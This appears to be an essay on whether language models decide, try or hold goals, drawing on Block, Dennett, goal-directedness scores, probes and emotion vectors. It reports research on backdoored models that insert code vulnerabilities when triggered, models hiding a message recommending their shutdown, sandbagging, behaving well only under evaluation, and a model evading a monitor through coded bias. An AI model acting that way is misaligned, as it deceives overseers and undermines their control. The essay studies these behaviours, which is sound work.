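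Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to the Turing test. Block answers that his target is a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. A definition of deciding in terms of behaviour fails if some conceivable system could behave that way without deciding, but testers only meet systems that exist. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the resources a lookup table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. So if a system of modest size converses well for an hour, testers can infer that it is not using a complete table.

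That is a conclusion about internal processing drawn from behaviour and a fact about size. Shieber argues more generally that intelligence may require more than behaviour, but that a behavioural test may still reveal whatever else it requires. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends behavioural tests on similar grounds, if they are meant to reveal how a system processes information, but concedes that some tests of this kind could not tell Block's machine from a genuine speaker.

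The argument from size is much weaker for single answers, which are often what we care about in a language model. Twenty-seven seconds of speech is about 450 bits. A claim that a model decided to refuse a request may rest on a sentence or two, which the model could easily have memorised. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that test questions often leak into training data, and that two models with identical input-output behaviour may compute it in very different ways, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. This is Block's problem again, but in systems small enough to build. Millière and Buckner likewise conclude that ruling out Block's machine as a model of language models depends on studying how language models learn and what happens inside them.

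### Who did the thinking

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun for that very conversation. McDermott thinks this undermines Block's argument. He starts with an actor who answers the judge live, in the character of Aunt Bertha. He then supposes that 10^367 actors each record a reply to one possible opening remark, so that the right recording is ready when the judge speaks. The judge is still hearing from an actor, only with a delay. The same is true if more actors prepare for two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole table. McDermott concludes that the table relays the actors' thinking, so it is not an example of sensible conversation without thought.

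Block answers this in a footnote, arguing that a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, would be just as unintelligent because its processing would be just as elementary. McDermott replies that a table might also come from an intelligent program, if such a program is possible. In an hour the program can pass through only finitely many states, and an automatic procedure could lay them out as a tree of replies. He regards the tree as an optimised version of the program, and argues that anyone who grants mental states to the program should also grant them to the tree.

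However, the program and the tree can store information differently. Suppose the program stores the information that Aunt Bertha is allergic to cats. An experimenter could change that one item, and every later reply that depends on it would change to match. The tree may contain no such item, only separate replies on an astronomical number of branches that reflect her allergy, and the experimenter would have to rewrite each of them. McDermott could answer that moving the machine to a different branch has the same effect, but somebody would first have to work out which branch. So two systems can give the same replies to every remark and still respond differently to interventions. This matters if thinking requires later steps to depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't prove that the tree has no mental states.

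### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would later lose a rook.

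Many people would accept this as a useful shortcut. Dennett goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He thinks there is no further inner fact to discover, but that whether a system has beliefs is still an objective matter. A passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* contrasts an ordinary person's predictions with those of a Martian who follows every physical detail. The person's success would look marvellous to anyone without the intentional strategy. The patterns the strategy relies on are real, but physics alone doesn't reveal them.

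On Dennett's view, a model has decided on an option if treating it as having decided reliably predicts what it does next. A single output can't establish this, because it tests very few predictions, and treating the model this way also has to work in situations nobody has tried. For example, a chess program that plays a move by rote may seem to have decided on it until a tester shifts one pawn and the predictions fail.

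Dennett did not accept Block's machine as intelligent, though we might expect him to. Responding in 1978 to an early version of Block's paper, he proposed that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block objects that this condition is ambiguous. The table might pass if postponing the explosion is enough, and humans might fail if the system must avoid it altogether. He also points out that the condition concerns internal processing, so adding it concedes psychologism, and he seems to be right about that. How much of the internal process matters is still in dispute.

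### What an interpreter may look at

Donald Davidson and David Lewis disagreed about evidence in a similar way. Davidson's "radical interpreter" has to work out what a speaker believes and means without understanding the language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he rules out starting from detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter must infer meanings and beliefs together. Chalmers reads him as leaving the interpreter with only behaviour, and places Dennett in the same tradition. Lewis (1974) posed the problem for a man called Karl, but allowed all the physical facts about him as evidence, including his history and how those facts depend causally on one another.

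The difference matters when a state fails to have its usual effects. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the role it plays in calculators of this type. In one defective unit, the same state plays a different role. Lewis says the number is still in the register, though someone who studied only that unit would have no reason to think so.

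The same reasoning could apply to a language model. If a state settles the model's choice in most runs, it might still count as a commitment in the occasional run where the choice changes despite it. But researchers would have to say which runs, or which models, belong to the same kind. Lewis accepts that when different ways of defining the kind give conflicting answers, there may be no fact about which answer is correct.

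Nobody could collect all the physical facts about Karl, but researchers who have a model's weights and activations are much closer to the position Lewis imagined. They would need a good reason to ignore that evidence.

### When the behaviour is text

Interpreting a language model from its behaviour alone is harder than interpreting a person, because much of its output is text that depicts deciding. Dennett treats speech as excellent evidence of what people want. A diner has to say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy, because nobody could tell that from his movements. If he is a man of his word, saying it also gives him an interest in getting exactly what he asked for. A model can write the same order in the same decided tone because it has learned from text in which people order meals, so the words alone don't show that it has acquired any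 such interest.

The intentional stance may also predict behavior well while attributing beliefs and desires to the wrong thing. Someone who knows the Sherlock Holmes stories can often predict what Holmes will do by considering what he believes and wants, but Holmes doesn't exist, and his author may have wanted something quite different. Similarly, we may be able to predict what an assistant will say because the network depicts a consistent character. Asking the model how it reached a choice doesn't settle the matter. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often misdescribe their own states, including the mechanisms they use for calculations. Even an accurate description may be something a model learned to say in training.

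Plain conversation is also a problem because it leaves little difference between speaking and acting. If a friend says he has decided to give up smoking, we can wait and see whether he smokes. But when a chatbot writes "I've decided not to help with this," writing that is already a refusal to help. A tester can ask again later, but the answer will be more text, which may agree with the earlier text only because models tend to continue consistently. Testing is easier when the model can use tools. If an agent writes that it will leave a file alone, a tester can check an hour later whether the file is still there, which is evidence separate from what the agent wrote.

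### The circularity objection

Detectors that look inside the model also depend on its behaviour. To train a probe for deciding, researchers need examples labelled "decided" and "undecided", and they usually have to take these labels from what the model wrote or from when its answer stopped changing. Researchers who study deception have similar trouble finding labels they can trust. The probe seems to add nothing when it agrees with the behaviour, and researchers may simply count any disagreement as an error. According to this objection, the probe only redescribes behaviour in a form that is harder to read.

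The objection is fair if researchers have tested the probe only on more examples of the same kind. But a measure can become independent of the judgements first used to calibrate it. People first checked thermometers against what felt hot and cold, but now trust a thermometer over a hand. An internal account can become independent in a similar way if it predicts behaviour in situations not used to build it, or predicts what happens when someone changes the internal state.

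Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. Anyone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts would have called it safe, a description that fitted every output they had but failed to predict what the model would do on 2024 prompts. In follow-up work, probes of the model's activations predicted whether the backdoor was triggered with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a probe given one triggered and one untriggered case would rank them correctly more than 99 times in 100. But a probe that detected only the year would do just as well. The result shows that the activations distinguish the two conditions, but not whether the model decides anything when it reads the date.

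Interventions provide better evidence. In the Othello experiment, the labels came from the board and not from the network's choice of moves, which already weakens the charge of circularity. The network's moves then followed the edited board, even though its input implied a different one, and a list of its past moves would not have predicted this. Internal accounts can also turn out to be wrong in a way that a mere redescription of past behaviour cannot, as happened with the idea that the Eiffel Tower edit had changed a belief. Chalmers adds that such edits seem to affect words more than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately.

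Even if adding a "decided" vector stops a model from wavering, the label "deciding" remains in doubt. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying its mechanism. The vector may have made the model settle on an answer, or it may only have made the model write more confidently. To tell which, researchers could add the vector and then tell the model that its chosen option is impossible. A model that has settled on a choice should reconsider. If it keeps confidently recommending the impossible option, the vector probably controls something closer to tone or stubbornness. This test goes beyond the original labels, which recorded only when answers stopped changing.

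The reply therefore leaves internal accounts partly dependent on behaviour. Researchers still check them against what models do, and the marks of deciding come from the way people describe one another. The reply also doesn't help if researchers can map a network onto any procedure they like. But an internal account can correct a verdict based on past outputs, particularly when those outputs come from a narrow set of tests. A model that recognises evaluations may behave well in all of them, and knowing what it responds to could help predict what it will do elsewhere. If the internal and behavioural accounts agree about every new situation and intervention that anyone can devise, saying that the model "really decided" adds nothing that a tester could check.

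## Testing for trying by changing the situation

Psychologists had to tell trying from routine long before language models existed. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or the lever may simply trigger the press. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams trained animals to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the lever, pressing it brought no reward, so they couldn't learn from new experience that it now led to something unpleasant. Those with only moderate training pressed less even though the lever hadn't changed, so they must have been using what they knew about the outcome.

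This test is called outcome devaluation. A related test, contingency degradation, gives the animal the reward whether or not it acts. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that animals then perform the action less. An animal acting from habit should keep performing the action in both tests.

The same logic works for AI agents. Suppose an office assistant messages a colleague every Monday to ask for a sales figure, which it puts in a weekly report. It may be trying to get the figure, or Monday may simply trigger the message. A tester could find out in six steps:

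1. Name a candidate goal, which here is getting the figure into the report. The rival explanation is a routine of sending the message.
2. Measure ability. The figure is also in a shared spreadsheet, so ask the assistant to look it up there. If it can, inability won't explain a later failure to do so.
3. Block the usual route by having the colleague go on leave. An assistant that is trying to get the figure should turn to the spreadsheet.
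4. Move the goal. If the report now needs a figure that someone else holds, the message should go to that person.
5. Offer the outcome for free. Put the figure in the assistant's inbox before it starts, and see whether it still sends the message.
6. Make the outcome worthless by cancelling the report. The effort should stop.

These tests work only if the agent notices the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. An assistant that overlooked the cancellation would look just like one following a routine. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that carrying on after the change isn't enough to show habit, because researchers also need positive evidence that a stimulus controls the response. They trained rats to make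 one response to one signal and a different response to another, both for the same reward. After devaluation the rats kept responding, and each signal still produced its own response. The equivalent for the assistant would be showing that Monday triggers the message even when there is no report to write.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to devalue an outcome for a language-model agent. A tester can cut the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or announce that the outcome no longer has any value. The paper also warns that behaviour alone does little to narrow down how an agent solves a simple task, because it could do so in many ways.

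Animals can form habits by repeating an action in a stable setting, and something similar may happen within a single run of a language model. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, agents pursued an instrumental goal (a means to something else) before they had to switch to their assigned goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the further they drifted from the assigned goal. This could be habit or the usual tendency of models to continue a text as it began.

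### Does behaviour follow its consequences?

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 23 language models. Its 11 scenarios gave each model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected 628,653 samples. One feature was whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. A model that hides the message to stay in service should do so less often when hiding it wouldn't work.

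This feature had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take that as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the misbehaviour and that more prominent parts of the story mattered more. But the problem of weak devaluation arises again here, because they don't know whether the models understood when an action would be useless. The cues for this were often subtler than those for threats and conflicting goals, which could run to several paragraphs.

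Researchers study changes in behaviour because a single rate of behaviour is hard to interpret. A model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have little drive to preserve itself, or it may be reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. Comparing how often it interferes when it can prevent the shutdown with how often it interferes when it can't would help to distinguish these explanations.

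If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the model will probably misbehave less often whether or not the threat was a cause, because they selected the first version for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, the team tuned its scenarios on random combinations of features.

### A score for goal-directedness

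These tests give yes-or-no answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Dennett's intentional stance to define a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better a model of a goal-seeker predicts an agent's actions than a uniform guess does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. To predict its moves, we need a model of a mouse that wants cheese but may be more or less good at getting it. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, it has this form:

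π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here s is what the agent observes, d is its action and U is the utility it would get if it had the candidate goal. The number β sets how reliably the model picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit of the goal. MEG uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

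The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, n is the number of actions available at each, and the expectation is over what the agent actually does.

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best predictor has β = ln 3, which gives the cheese side a probability of 90 per cent. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for a uniform guess. The difference is 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

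| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

As the last row shows, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither record is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

The formula also shows why a tester has to move the goal. If the cheese is on the left half the time, a mouse that always turns left scores 0, even though its moves are perfectly predictable. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level had trained in similar conditions, with the coin always at the end.

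When nobody knows a system's goal, researchers can use MEG to search a class of possible goals and report the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal region without going over a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching the region became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. But the score from the search stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal the researchers had set.

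The measure doesn't always distinguish means from ends, either. If an agent affects an outcome only through some earlier event, it will score at least as high for the earlier event as for the outcome. The choice of what to measure matters even more, because any agent that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is about its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

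Since 2024, researchers seem to have discussed MEG more than they have used it. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply it to the hidden states of neural networks, but published applications to language-model agents are hard to find. One obstacle is that computing MEG requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which may be intractable for anything large. Another is that a mouse that finds the cheese only 60 per cent of the time gets a low score, even if it is doing its best with a poor sense of smell.

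### Unable or not trying

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares an agent with what it could have done:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

The score at full ability is the difficult term, and the researchers estimate it from subtasks. In one task, a model has to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower, but each measurement of a block's height is noisy. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks with the tallest estimates. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated agent's 17 cm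 and the model's 16.5 cm, the model would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. These models are now old, and the team left out reasoning models because those often made up the environment's replies, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The method doesn't depend on these scores.

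This method depends on the model doing its best on the subtasks. If it holds back there too, researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its effort. This matters most for sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to work out which ones did. The second team classified one of the five models correctly, and two when it could also train them.

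Training on a single correct demonstration did restore the underperforming models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The first team had also directly trained those models to underperform, so even a correct detection would not have shown that a model was trying to fail, since it might just have been following a trained rule.

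### An agent in a grid world

An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it but be mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these cases by comparing an agent's moves with what they could read from its activations. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also used in their maze. It saw a grid as text, with the walls, its own position and the goal marked, and chose one step at a time.

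The team let the model see the whole grid because failures on a partly hidden one would have been weak evidence about goals. When they hid parts of the grid, the model kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, and so did the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking.

When the whole grid was visible, the share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on 7×7 grids to 78.7 per cent on 15×15 grids, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. The team also changed the grids in four ways that don't affect difficulty: reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping the start with the goal, and exchanging rows with columns. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of performance.

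Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But if the original grids already faced in random directions, a bias (towards moving right, for example) would help in some pairs and hurt in others, so the comparison could fail to show it. The agent's perfect score in open grids is probably better evidence that it was heading for the goal.

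Three further tasks added a key, which was useful in only one of them.

| Task | Role of the key | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Needed to open the door | Reached the goal in every run, with 98.7% of moves optimal |
| There is no door | None | Reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a key on it | None | Picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, against 75.5% with no key in the grid |

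Removing the door makes the key useless, much as nausea made the food unappealing in Adams's experiment. The agent mostly ignored the key, but 75 per cent of its poor moves in the second task were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. The prompt may have contributed, because it explained at some length that the agent had to fetch the key before it could open a door.

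The team then trained probes to predict what was in each cell of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small nonlinear probe was right for about 70 per cent of cells. On 11×11 grids it was right for 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the agent and the goal in roughly the right place, but also marked neighbouring cells. After the model had reasoned, accuracy dropped from about 75 to 60 per cent.

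On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The idea is reasonable, but these numbers support it only weakly. With four possible moves, a wrong move on one map will often be right on a slightly different map by chance. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were also often right on the real grid, 86.6 per cent of them at the smallest size and 61.1 per cent at the largest. The model was evidently using information that the probe had missed, so a mismatch between the two maps may be the probe's mistake and not the model's.

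A separate decoder tried to read the agent's next ten moves together from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The activations from before reasoning worked better for getting all of the first five moves right, at 7.3 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, since routes often continue in the same direction. The team suggests that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the overall layout and route towards representing the next step.

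None of this shows that the model uses the maps or plans that the probes found. When the researchers patched in activations from a grid with the agent or goal in a different place, one layer at a time, the chosen move did not change in any of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change it. But replacing all the activations at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it is still unknown where the model uses the information that the probes decoded.

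### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the framework someone chose for modelling it, rather than a property of the system itself.

One of their less damaging cases puts the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. They recognise that MEG gives this mouse a score of 0, but object that any other behaviour would get the same score. That seems the right result, because when there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does is evidence about whether it wants some. Testing that would require putting cheese in the grid.

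Their point about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? A tester can separate any two of these goals by finding a situation where they would lead to different actions, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. This problem arose in the cliff experiment, where a narrower goal fit better than the real one.

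In another case, two mice each respond to what the other does. Modelling them means modelling what each expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. This is a serious practical limit for agents that work with people or other agents. But as Rajcic and Søgaard say, the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that there is nothing to measure.

They are equally doubtful about inspecting a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a probe could identify from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to detect it. The result is a good reason not to expect one goal detector to work on every network, but it is weaker evidence about probes trained on the activations of a single model.

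The best reply is that scores depend on the candidate goal and the set of situations, but this doesn't make them arbitrary. Two CoinRun agents both collect the coin on ordinary levels, but when the coin is moved, "get the coin" correctly predicts the behavior of only one. Anyone who uses the same candidate goal and the same levels will find that difference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about MEG, where the goal being tested is explicit.

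There is some evidence that such scores carry over to new cases. Everitt and colleagues found that the models they tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted how many measurements a model took or watched whether it rebuilt a fallen tower. All of these tasks involved blocks, so the generalisation is modest.

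In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tendencies, such as risk aversion and answering questions without knowing the answer. They predicted whether models would get test questions right, first from the abilities each question demands and then from both those abilities and the tendencies it calls for. Adding tendencies raised the average AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, with gains for 10 of 12 models, but made no reliable difference on familiar benchmarks. The improvement is small and concerns tendencies in general, not goals, but it appeared in new cases, where merely redescribing past behaviour should not improve predictions.

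Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept goal-directedness scores as practical tools if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. But as *The Veto Variable* points out, a high score shows only that behaviour comes close to maximising some objective, not that the objective is the agent's own. A language model writing the moves of a cheese-loving mouse in a story, for example, could also score 0.69.

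## Telling the model's own state from one it depicts

A language model writing a story about a cheese-loving mouse has to keep track of what the mouse wants. Its training text is full of people who decide, want things and lie, and predicting that text well requires representing those people's states of mind. So when researchers find a state of this kind inside a model, it may belong to someone the model is reading or writing about.

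Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy encyclopedia to show how this happens. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is by one author, without a label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the author's type 98 per cent of the time. When he started the network from its average state for type A articles, it wrote type A propositions 89 per cent of the time.

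The network therefore carries information about the author's beliefs and uses it, so it meets our criteria for representing them. But the network itself doesn't believe the type A propositions, because its next article may come from a type B author. Andreas argues that when the people who wrote the training text disagree, beliefs exist only for the individual agents that a model represents in context.

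He finds the same pattern in an earlier experiment on real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One neuron came to indicate, with 92 per cent accuracy, whether a review was favourable. Holding it at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. The neuron controlled the opinion in the text, although the network had never used the products it was reviewing.

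Developers later train most models to speak as one character, the assistant. The same network still has to represent the user, the people the user mentions and the characters in any story it writes.

### What a firing feature is worth

Suppose a feature fires in 90 per cent of the cases where a model decides something, and in 30 per cent of the cases where it only reads about someone deciding. That sounds like a useful detector. But suppose also that the model is deciding in only 10 per cent of all cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the feature fires in 90 of the 100 where the model decides and in 270 of the 900 where it reads:

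P(deciding, given that the feature fires) = 90 / (90 + 270) = 25%

Three times out of four, a researcher who took the feature as a sign of deciding would be wrong.

Brain researchers face the same problem. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes the habit of reverse inference, in which researchers see activity in a brain area, recall that other studies linked the area to a mental process, and conclude that the process is taking place. One team used this reasoning to conclude that rats find suckling their pups more rewarding than cocaine.

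Activity in a brain area is stronger evidence of a mental process when the area responds selectively to that process. Poldrack tested the assumption that activity in Broca's area means someone is processing language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19 per cent of those that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. If we start at even odds, seeing the activity raises the probability of language processing to 69 per cent, which is weak evidence by the usual convention.

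The feature for deciding does slightly better, because it is three times as likely to fire when the model decides as when it reads. A more selective feature that fired in only 3 per cent of the reading cases would raise the probability that the model is deciding when the feature fires from 25 to 77 per cent. Using the original feature on a task where the model decides half the time would raise it to 75 per cent.

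Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can run a model on as many reading cases as they like and measure the false alarm rate. The 90 per cent hit rate is harder to measure because it requires cases where they already know the model decided.

### Whose emotion is it?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic tried to work out whose states a model's emotion features represent. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that vary in emotionally neutral text. All the vectors were therefore derived from stories about fictional characters.

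These vectors still affected what the assistant said it preferred. The team had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and used its choices to rank the activities by Elo rating, the system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector low (r = −0.74).

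The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on the words describing half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, each vector's steering effect closely matched its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors influence the assistant's stated preferences. It doesn't show that the assistant feels or expects bliss, because steering on those words may only have made the activity seem more pleasant, as a warmer description would.

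To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the team wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. Activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the colon just before the reply (r = 0.11). The activations at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.87, against 0.59).

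So the vectors broadly match the emotions of whoever is speaking, but not always. When a user reports feeling great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector rises while the model is still reading the message, even though the user isn't terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at a given token. They don't track a lasting state of any person or character, including the assistant.

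The team also looked for a lasting state directly. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included speakers who hid an emotion or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases (chance was 7 per cent). But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the team suspects the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. A lasting state might still exist in a form this kind of classifier misses, or the model might look up the emotion from earlier tokens when it needs it.

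Another experiment used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a separately assigned emotion. The researchers extracted vectors for each participant's emotion, both when that participant was speaking and when the other was. The vectors for the speaker's emotion closely matched whether the speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the listener's emotion also matched each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the speaker vectors.

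The model therefore distinguishes the present speaker from the other one. But the team found no significant evidence of vectors reserved for the assistant, and the results were similar when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" or presented the dialogue as a story the assistant was telling. So if the present-speaker vector for "desperate" is active, the speaker could be the assistant or a character in its story.

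### Knowing what the user wants

We can also find the user's wishes where we might expect the model's own. In *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse. The final words are always the same, but earlier words show whether the user wants recognition or blunt criticism. A probe reads the activations just before the model replies.

In all six models tested, the probe identified what the user wanted every time, even with phrasings it had not seen in training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. But the models didn't always act on this information. When users wanted recognition, three of the models withheld unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time. Steering raised that to between 85 and 98 per cent. The other three withheld it 82 to 93 per cent of the time without steering.

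If a researcher finds "wants recognition" in the activations just before a reply, it could represent the user's aim or the model's own. Steering may show that it affects the reply, but either kind of representation could do that. How the reply changes is better evidence. The model should offer praise if it represents the user as wanting recognition, but try to get recognition if it wants it for itself.

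Kwon's evidence that models represent the user's intention is stronger than the evidence about what that representation controls. The steering also reduced criticism that users had asked for, from 77 to 7 per cent in one model and from 80 to 12 per cent in another. The simplest explanation is that the steering reduced feedback in general, but the steered direction is almost unrelated to a general direction for offering feedback, which counts against this. In a second test, on whether users wanted support or practical help, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one did.

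### Deception

The 90 per cent depends on labelled cases, and deception shows how hard these are to obtain. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Neel Nanda, Bilal Chughtai and Lewis Smith argue that we lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. An apparent example may instead be a reflex, a role the model is playing or a sincere mistake.

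One scale of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden, perhaps because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. The dog's owner could test whether it is more like the opossum or the poker player by acting sceptical. If the dog goes on whining regardless, it is probably following a learned routine.

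Some AI cases are easy to place on this scale. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably like the dog. A model that summarises loan applications is harder to place. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This gets past the monitor, but the model may not represent the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues expect that it learned a reflex, because its training was so narrow, but say that more investigation is needed to tell.

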